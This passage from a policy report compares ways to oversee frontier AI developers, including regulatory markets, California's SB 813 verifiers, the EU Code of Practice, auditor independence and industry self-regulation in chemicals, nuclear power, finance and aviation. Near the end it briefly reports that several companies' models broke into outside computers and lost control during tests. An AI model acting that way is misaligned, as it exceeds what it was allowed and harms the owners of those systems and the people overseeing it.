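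A politicised overseer could also be too harsh. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in June, the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to switch both off worldwide within hours. Sen. Warner's office (2026) describes what followed as eighteen days of negotiation "outside of public view", over a security concern that later turned out to be a narrow way around the models' safeguards. Warner allows that the administration may have had real security concerns. But if the government can restrict a company's models without publishing its reasons, it could also restrict another company's models for bad reasons.

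Opponents of regulation can fairly cite the episode as a warning about giving officials more power, but the Institute for Law & AI cited it as a reason to pass a statute. Congress could require officials to publish their reasons, set a deadline for decisions and let companies appeal to a court. It could also require the testing centre to publish its results, which would make quiet interference harder under any president.

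States provide some further protection. If a federal overseer was too lenient with a favoured company, a state attorney general could still act, as California's did against OpenAI. Rost's resilience test checks for this kind of backup, and Congress would remove much of it by overriding state laws completely. The drawback of state regulation is that developers have to follow several sets of rules, some of which may conflict. Amodei, whose company would have to follow those rules, still thinks "states should be free to go further in most areas".

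## The case for private regulators under public authority

Companies have reasons to regulate themselves leniently, and government agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier AI. Some scholars and legislators therefore propose giving the daily work of regulation to private organisations that answer to a government.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes two deficits. Legislatures and agencies can't turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough (the technical deficit). Companies and engineers' committees can, but the public never chose them to decide how much risk it should accept (the democratic deficit). Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, a company the proposal would regulate.

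Hadfield and Clark think private experts can reasonably set a standard when everyone agrees on its goal. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. AI standards often involve more disputed questions, such as when it is unfair for a system to treat two groups differently. The public may not even see how a standard answers them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

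Frontier AI has some of both problems. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help terrorists make a biological weapon, but people disagree about how many months of delay a small reduction in that risk is worth.

### Industry as co-regulator in the United States and China

Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that the technology industry already acts as a co-regulator of AI in both the United States and China. American states lead on AI rules while the federal government does little. China is more centralised, but its local governments carry out national AI policy and experiment with their own versions. In both countries, officials at each level depend on companies because companies supply the technology and control access to it. Companies often use differences between jurisdictions to their advantage. For example, an American state that hopes to attract data centres has a reason to regulate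 a developer less strictly if the developer could build them elsewhere.

Jason Jia-Xi Wu argues that it is misleading to describe the AI race as free American companies against an all-powerful Chinese state. He says this description presents Americans with a false choice between "big government" and "small government" and hides options such as public-private partnerships.

The similarity has limits. Hadfield and Clark note that Chinese law requires private companies to have an internal Communist Party organisation, which lets the party-state see directly what they are doing. American officials have no such access. Wu's argument is also about how companies behave, and does not prove that they regulate well. But it suggests that keeping companies out of regulation is unrealistic, so a government has to decide which powers to keep for itself.

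### Regulatory markets

The main proposals divide those powers differently. The table compares three of them with the EU's Code of Practice, which is already in use.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks the company | Who pays for the checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Government sets the outcomes; private regulators write the detail | A licensed private regulator that the company chooses | The company | The private regulator can penalise the company; the government can revoke the regulator's licence |
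| California's SB 813 | The state sets criteria for verifiers, which propose their own methods | A state-approved verifier, if the company wants one | Usually the company | The state can withdraw its approval of the verifier |
| Industry body with government backing | The body, with government approval | The body's inspectors | All member companies, through fees | The body, with appeal to the government |
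| EU Code of Practice | Law sets the duties; outside experts drafted the detail | The company, then EU officials | The company for its own checks; the EU for official ones | The European Commission |

In a regulatory market, a government requires companies to buy regulation from a private regulator that it has licensed. Clark and Hadfield first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their later article applies it to the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon:

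1. The government announces when it will begin licensing firms that test models, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
2. It sets the outcome it wants, which is high confidence that a model won't help non-state groups produce certain toxins.
3. Testing firms apply with their own methods, and an expert group decides which are good enough.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed firm and pays its fee. It can switch to another firm later.
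5. The expert group keeps evaluating the firms and refines its requirements as it learns more. A firm that falls short can lose its licence.

Private regulation is meant to attract money and talent to safety testing. An engineer who found a faster way to detect dangerous abilities could start a company, raise investment and sell the method to every developer. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the same incentives or support. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had long favoured leaving AI rules to industry, but in 2024 he called for a market in AI testing companies.

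A testing firm could hold licences in several countries, so a developer might meet all of those countries' requirements with one set of tests. The United States and China wouldn't have to agree on technical standards, because each could license only the firms that met its own goals.

The market for private regulators may be too small, however. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers couldn't easily support several competing regulators. Only six companies signed the White House accord. A testing firm that earned half its income from each of two signatories would be reluctant to upset either and risk losing it as a client.

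The proposal also suits common harms better than rare ones. Officials can count car accidents and compare private regulators within a year or two. But suppose a lenient regulator's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a stricter regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lenient regulator would still have a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5% for the stricter one, so officials would learn almost nothing from comparing their records.

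Governments would have to test the private regulators rather than every AI model, perhaps by giving each regulator a model with a hidden dangerous ability and seeing which of them found it. Hadfield and Clark suggest broadly similar stress tests for regulators of drones, and accept that governments would need technical expertise to evaluate private regulators. A government would probably need fewer experts for this than for testing every model itself, but they would have to be good enough to catch a weak regulator.

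### California's verification law

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government has approved to assess AI systems. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a system for approving these organisations. Early versions of the bill offered developers legal protection in return for certification, but legislators removed nearly all of that protection.

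The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the bill, as it stood that spring, would have made the developer of a certified model immune from lawsuits over injuries or property damage the model caused, unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee imagined a company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system but put its cars on the road anyway, causing a pedestrian's death. The family could not have sued the company or the developer. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

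The bill's author first agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. Later versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dropped this presumption too. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the bill's standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer can therefore show a court that it passed an audit, but it could probably have done so without the bill. Lawyers for consumers had told the committee that courts already consider whether a company followed reasonable safety practices.

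Under the law, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for approving verifiers and its procedures for suspending them. Applicants must propose their own tests and show that they have the necessary expertise. The agency will also consider whether an applicant is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish what it found at any company.

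No developer has to hire a verifier, which may help explain why the bill passed so easily. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a final vote of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and no votes against it in the Senate. With the immunity gone, developers' main reason to volunteer is that customers, insurers or government buyers may trust a verified model more.

The software trade group BSA still objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. It wanted policymakers to decide where verification was necessary before they built a system to govern the verifiers. Other business groups had opposed a related bill partly because proper standards for AI auditors didn't exist yet, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Each objection is reasonable alone, but a legislature that accepted both would never require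 an audit, because the requirement and the standards would each have to wait for the other.

Other legislators have tried to make verification compulsory. A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. State officials can read the full reports, and developers must publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The draft Great American AI Act in Congress would have required developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The federal testing centre would have written the verifiers' conflict-of-interest rules, reviewed their results and referred possible violations to the attorney general. Both measures connect private verification to public enforcement much more closely than SB 813 does.

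### An industry body with government backing

Developers could instead set up a single organisation to regulate all of them. Its staff would write detailed rules and inspect the companies, and a disciplinary panel could fine or suspend those that broke the rules. The government would make membership compulsory, approve the rules and hear appeals, much as it does with FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Thomas has proposed a version of this for frontier AI, and Daws reported that Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force may let the industry create one.

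Compulsory membership would stop a developer from escaping the rules by resigning. Government approval could also reduce the antitrust problem, since competitors who jointly delay a risky product are safer from prosecution if a public agency has authorised the delay.

A developer couldn't shop for a lenient inspector, because there would be only one. Developers might still make that inspector lenient by acting together. If fees depended on revenue, the two or three largest developers could provide most of its budget, and they would share an interest in cheap inspections. They might also favour rules that new competitors would find hard to meet. Outside directors and government approval of the rules would help, but only if officials were willing to withhold approval.

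### The EU's Code of Practice in late 2026

Europe has gone furthest in combining privately drafted rules with public enforcement, because the AI Act's duties bind even developers that don't sign the Code of Practice.

Much of the code concerns how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment, which requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This division of responsibility resembles the accord's layers, but the accord doesn't mention resources. The Commission published the analysis in October 2026 because the commitment needed clarifying, and included a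 checklist for companies. It seems that outside drafters can write rules quickly but still leave a lot for officials to interpret.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with €50 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

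The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than thirty developers and covered safety and copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. In October the procedure for imposing fines was still a draft. Under that draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission has begun to use its investigative powers, but these early steps can't show how willing it will be to fine a large American company or take its model off the market.

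European officials still depend on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, reports his criticism and also describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The breach happened in July, before the Commission could enforce the developers' duties, so the next serious incident will be a fairer test.

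### When a company chooses its own auditor

Regulatory markets and verification organisations share a weakness with the accord, because in all of them the developer chooses and pays the organisation that checks it. Suppose five approved firms each charge $2 million for an audit. Four would make a developer fix a fault, delaying its new model by a month, and the fifth would call the fault minor. If the delay would cost $1 billion in sales, choosing the fifth firm protects sales worth 500 times the audit fee.

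A developer can get a lenient audit without bribing anyone. It can ask each firm about its methods before signing a contract, keep an awkward subject out of the audit or decline to renew. Stricter firms will notice which kind of auditor gets hired, and some may relax their standards to stay in business. A California Senate committee warned of this "race to the bottom" among certifiers.

Hadfield and Clark expect licensing to stop private regulators from competing by being lenient, since each would have to achieve the outcomes the government had set and could compete only on cost and efficiency. That works if officials can measure safety accurately. If they can't, a cheap and lenient regulator may look as good as a careful one.

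Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Desai's company sells AI audits, so she would benefit from rules that made accredited auditors more valuable, but her description of the gap is accurate.

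An evaluator can also depend on a company for more than its fee. The evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face breach using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR did this work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may have been entirely fair, but an investigator who needs such help from the company under investigation can't easily continue if the company withdraws it.

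### Lessons from the audit reforms of 2002

Congress faced a similar problem after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let public companies choose and pay their auditors, but changed the conditions in four main ways:

- Independent directors hire and oversee the auditor, a job that managers had often done.
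- An audit firm can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company whose accounts it audits.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A public board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Public companies and brokers pay for the board through compulsory fees.

The accord includes a committee of independent directors but doesn't require the committee to choose the auditor. It has no equivalent of the other three reforms. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that even the FRONTIER Act would let oversight begin too late, because it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Months after an accident, an investigator may need such records to learn what an auditor saw and what it ignored.

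Legislators have developed accreditation further than any other remedy. As it stood in 2025, a companion to SB 813 would have had the state enrol AI auditors and publish a list of them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. An auditor could not have held any financial interest in the company it audited beyond its fee, and would have had to keep its records for at least ten years, according to another California Legislature analysis. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms and those with obvious conflicts of interest, but it does less to stop developers from shopping around for the most lenient firm on the list.

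Rotating auditors would limit what an auditor could gain by pleasing one client. The 2002 act requires the audit partner to rotate but lets the company keep the same firm, which still wants to keep the account. AI rules could require a new firm every few years, although each new firm would have to learn how the developer's systems work. The supply of auditors is also a problem. The business groups that opposed California's companion bill called the present AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", and if only two firms could do the work, a developer would alternate between them.

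Pooled fees would go further. Anthropic's June 2026 plan suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could assign each of them an auditor. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient auditor, but they also couldn't leave a slow or incompetent one, so this remedy gives up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. The political pressure on the federal testing centre also suggests that a government appointee running the fund might not be independent either.

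Published findings would let outsiders notice an auditor that passes everyone. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the developer's own risk assessment. They couldn't disclose everything, since details of a security flaw might help an attacker, but the developer would find it harder to hide an unfavourable conclusion.

Of these remedies, pooled fees with assigned auditors would do the most to stop companies from shopping for auditors, because the others still let companies choose their own. They would work best alongside a public inspector that checked the auditors' competence, as the accounting board does. None of this will be ready for the accord's first audits. The six companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before California has to publish its criteria for approving verifiers.

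## What self-regulation has achieved in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators, stockbrokers and aircraft manufacturers have regulated themselves to some degree, under very different conditions. The chemical industry has the best statistics, because the law required its plants to report their pollution whether or not they had joined the industry's safety programme.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

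In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. American companies had good reason to act together, because polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

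*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Members had to reduce their waste, for example, but chose their own targets and could have complied by saving office paper. Each member's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year. A board member of the trade association that ran the programme described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistent breaches but had never done so.

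King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit and scored every plant against that figure. Then they compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

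Companies that joined the programme tended to pollute more than others in their branch of the industry, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Their study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme didn't help, but only weak evidence that it made pollution worse. Estimates that use data up to 2001 and account for which companies chose to join are less favourable to the programme, with members' plants emitting about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

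The whole chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so an association that looked only at its own members could have declared the Responsible Care programme a great success. The American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures of this kind. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but we can learn little from that figure without knowing what non-members did.

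The programme seems to have done much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

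A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI companies' own rules should work better against some dangers than others. A developer loses a valuable asset if someone steals its model, so it has a strong reason to follow its own security policy. It bears a much smaller share of the harm if someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon.

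In 2005 Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme, began requiring outside certification, which many critics of self-regulation recommend. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents.

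Those results are discouraging for the White House accord. Certifiers in the chemical programme check mainly whether a company has a proper management system, much as the accord's auditors will check whether controls are "operating as intended". A company can pass either kind of audit without reducing the harm it causes. The studies don't show that all outside checks are useless, since these certifiers weren't measuring emissions against a fixed limit.

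### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry created a much stricter system of self-regulation after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and said the industry must also set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mostly of their chief executives.

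The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. About 20 inspectors visited each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. Over two weeks, they watched operators in simulator exercises and reviewed maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

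Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and showed them a list of every site's grade. An executive whose plant had earned a 4 had to explain it to the others. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the list as a forced ranking from best to worst.

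The executives cared about each other's plants because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Rees named his 1994 book on the industry's transformation, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this shared risk, and he considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The companies were also tied together financially, because the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, a critic of federal nuclear regulation, argues that the utilities realised after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance.

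INPO still couldn't force a member to fix a badly run plant. Its president, Zack Pate, described the history of the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in a letter that a company executive sent to the federal regulator (Austin, 1988). INPO found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. After an inspection a year later, INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, and Pate wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers reacted defensively, and by late 1986 the plant had risen only to the second-lowest grade.

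On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Some had also played video games in the control room. Six contract engineers from General Electric had gone to the NRC because telling the utility's managers had achieved nothing. That December, the utility at first refused to show its investigation files to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body.

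INPO spotted the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, which is a strong argument for inspectors who know the work, but a public regulator had to close the plant. INPO later put further pressure on the company by asking it to send Pate's letter to its insurer, its co-owners and the NRC. According to the oil spill commission, by 2011 a grade of 5 from INPO triggered a shutdown, and INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s.

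Nobody can say exactly how much of the nuclear industry's improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. The case for INPO depends on detailed accounts of how it worked, which are persuasive but can't provide a numerical estimate of its effect like those for chemical plants.

### FINRA and the investment banks

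American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory organisation with powers that INPO lacks. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The largest association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. FINRA can also fine firms and bar individual brokers. The SEC approves its rules, hears appeals and inspects FINRA.

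FINRA routinely disciplines brokers, but it has missed very large frauds. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years while he stole billions of dollars through his investment advisory business. FINRA had no authority over investment advisers, but the SEC did, and it also failed to catch him despite detailed warnings, so government regulation did no better than self-regulation in this case.

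In 2004 the SEC tried a much looser arrangement with the largest investment banks, letting them assess their own risks under a programme that the oil spill commission describes as entirely voluntary. The programme was meant to fill a gap that Congress had left in the law. The banks badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them. In 2008, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch sold themselves to larger banks, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that year and called it "fundamentally flawed".

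AI companies are more like those investment banks than like stockbrokers, because they too assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. An important difference is that the accord brings in outside auditors, although the companies choose them.

### Boeing's delegated certification

In aviation, the government writes the safety rules but lets manufacturers do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The oil spill commission gives the usual reason for such arrangements: few people have the necessary expertise, and the government can't match what private companies pay them. This problem is more extreme in AI.

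Delegating regulatory work to companies has a respectable record. From February 2009 to April 2018, while Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work, no passenger died in an accident on an American airline. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The company later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep that training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

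Boeing still paid the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA a say over which employees do the work and forbade manufacturers to interfere with them.

The FAA had all the legal authority that supporters of AI regulation want, including the power to refuse to certify Boeing's 737 MAX. But it could only act on what it knew, and it relied on Boeing for that information. The small federal centre that tests AI models is less able than the FAA was to notice when a company has left something out.

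### Which companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

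Their finding about threats seems to conflict with the view of Andrew King, Lenox's co-author, who writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. Both could be right, since a company that makes a promise to escape punishment may lose interest once the danger has passed, while one that expects regular inspections has a lasting reason to behave. If so, a politician who threatens AI companies with a law and then accepts a pledge instead may get a weaker pledge than one who sends inspectors every year.

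The result about poor compliers also matters for AI, because a voluntary scheme can help careful developers become more careful but is least likely to change careless ones.

### How frontier AI compares

The older cases suggest that self-regulation is more likely to work when one company's accident hurts the others, outsiders can measure the harm, the scheme can expel a member and expulsion does that member real harm, and a government is ready to act. The schemes differed most on the last two conditions.

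| Arrangement | What a company risked by leaving or being expelled | Government role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Its place in the trade association | Enforced environmental law, but not the codes | No sign of lower pollution; fewer accidents |
| INPO | Affordable insurance, in practice | The NRC could close a plant | Much safer plants, by most accounts |
| FINRA | Its right to do business | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Routine discipline, but some very large frauds missed |
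| SEC's investment bank programme | Very little | The SEC supervised only banks that volunteered | Failed within four years |
| Boeing's delegation | Its authority to approve its own work | The FAA certified the aircraft | Long safe period, then two crashes |

**Shared fate.** Anthropic's warning to investors about accidents at other developers suggests that frontier AI partly meets this condition. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would surely bring political trouble for the rest. There are also few companies to organise, as only six signed the accord. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that just 26 utilities owned all the American reactor sites, and counts this among the reasons INPO would be hard to copy in the oil industry.

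But nuclear utilities weren't competing for the same customers. As King and Lenox point out, government regulation had reduced economic competition among them, so one utility gained little from another's difficulties. An AI developer can win customers from a rival whose model misbehaves, unless the accident scares people away from AI altogether. It may therefore have less reason to help that rival improve. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns of free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's good name without helping to earn it.

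INPO's inspections would be hard to copy in AI. Engineers from one utility can inspect another's reactor without learning much of commercial value, but a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth a great deal to Google. Competition law is another obstacle, although Congress could remove it. Congress could also give frontier developers a stronger stake in each other's safety by making them contribute to the cost of each other's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators.

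Without a federal law that made plants report their pollution, we would not know that Responsible Care failed to reduce it. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. It would be impossible for frontier AI today because, although California collects reports of critical incidents, no agency publishes comparable figures for every developer over several years.

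Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, a problem the nuclear industry also faced. INPO dealt with it by tracking smaller signs of trouble, such as workers' exposure to radiation and the performance of safety systems. AI developers could do something similar. If every company used the same definition, an inspector could track, from year to year, figures such as OpenAI's count of its losses of control during testing. Comparisons would be harder than for reactors, which run for decades, because a leading AI model may be out of date within months.

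**Expulsion.** Frontier AI does not meet this condition, because the accord has no procedure for removing a company, and a company that left would keep its customers and its right to release models. King and Lenox argue that this was the main weakness of Responsible Care, because companies could benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. Membership may even have been a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike. The accord carries the same risk until auditors' findings become public.

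Insurers could provide the missing penalty by refusing to cover developers that fail inspections. Ellis, who ran INPO, listed insurance rates among its sources of influence, along with numerical grades and pressure from the industry. Nuclear insurance works partly because federal law limits what operators have to pay. Without a similar limit, insurers may not want to cover an AI catastrophe.

The American government can hurt an AI company, but a threat improves behaviour only if companies can avoid the punishment by behaving well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to close because its operators were asleep, and every other utility could see how to avoid the same punishment. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models wasn't based on a published standard, so a developer that kept every promise in the accord couldn't be sure of avoiding the next order.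 Frontier developers also don't need a licence to operate, unlike utilities that run nuclear reactors.

### Substitutes, complements and foreign rivals

INPO, FINRA and Boeing's certification unit all worked alongside a government regulator, and Responsible Care supplemented environmental laws that applied to every plant. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing is "not a substitute for government". Besides the investment banks, it cited electric utilities, which had opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations. The federal government accepted the industry's voluntary plan instead of regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

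The commission chose those two examples as warnings, so we can't use them to estimate how often substitutes fail. Hollywood's film ratings have replaced government censorship in the United States for more than half a century, and few people want it back. But parents can watch a film and judge the rating for themselves, and a wrong rating does little damage. Parents can't check for themselves whether an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, and a wrong assessment could do serious damage.

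None of these schemes began as a way to win an international contest, so they don't directly test the claim that the United States should rely on self-regulation while it races China. The closest case is Boeing, which launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to answer a new model from its European rival, Airbus. Competition was a large part of the pressure to finish quickly and keep pilot training short. Boeing then lost its market position because of the shortcuts. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did, and Airbus delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing that year. The race with China has a military side that the contest with Airbus mostly lacked, so some delays could matter more. Still, weak oversight hurt Boeing far more than a few extra months of certification would have.

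The nuclear industry offers a more hopeful precedent. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 showed Western utilities that a Soviet accident could damage them too. In May 1989, before the Cold War had ended, operators from both sides met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges for operators from different countries to inspect one another's plants. They could exchange advice on running power stations without discussing how to build weapons. American and Chinese AI developers would find it harder to separate civilian from military knowledge, since the same model can write business software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

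## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

AI developers have been making safety promises to governments since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to check some of them. Researchers have no official figures like those for American chemical plants, so they have had to score companies mainly on what the companies publish about themselves. It became easier to judge what companies actually did in the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into outside computers during tests.

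### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments of 2023 fill three pages and contain eight promises:

1. Test models for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, using both staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
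5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Publish what models can and can't do, and what risks they pose.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. When President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, he left the commitments in place.

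Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, including nine that had already signed the White House commitments. Under the Seoul commitments, which deal with severe risks, each company promised to publish a safety framework and decide what level of risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

### Scoring the White House commitments

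*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete study of the 2023 promises. It turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

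Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked.

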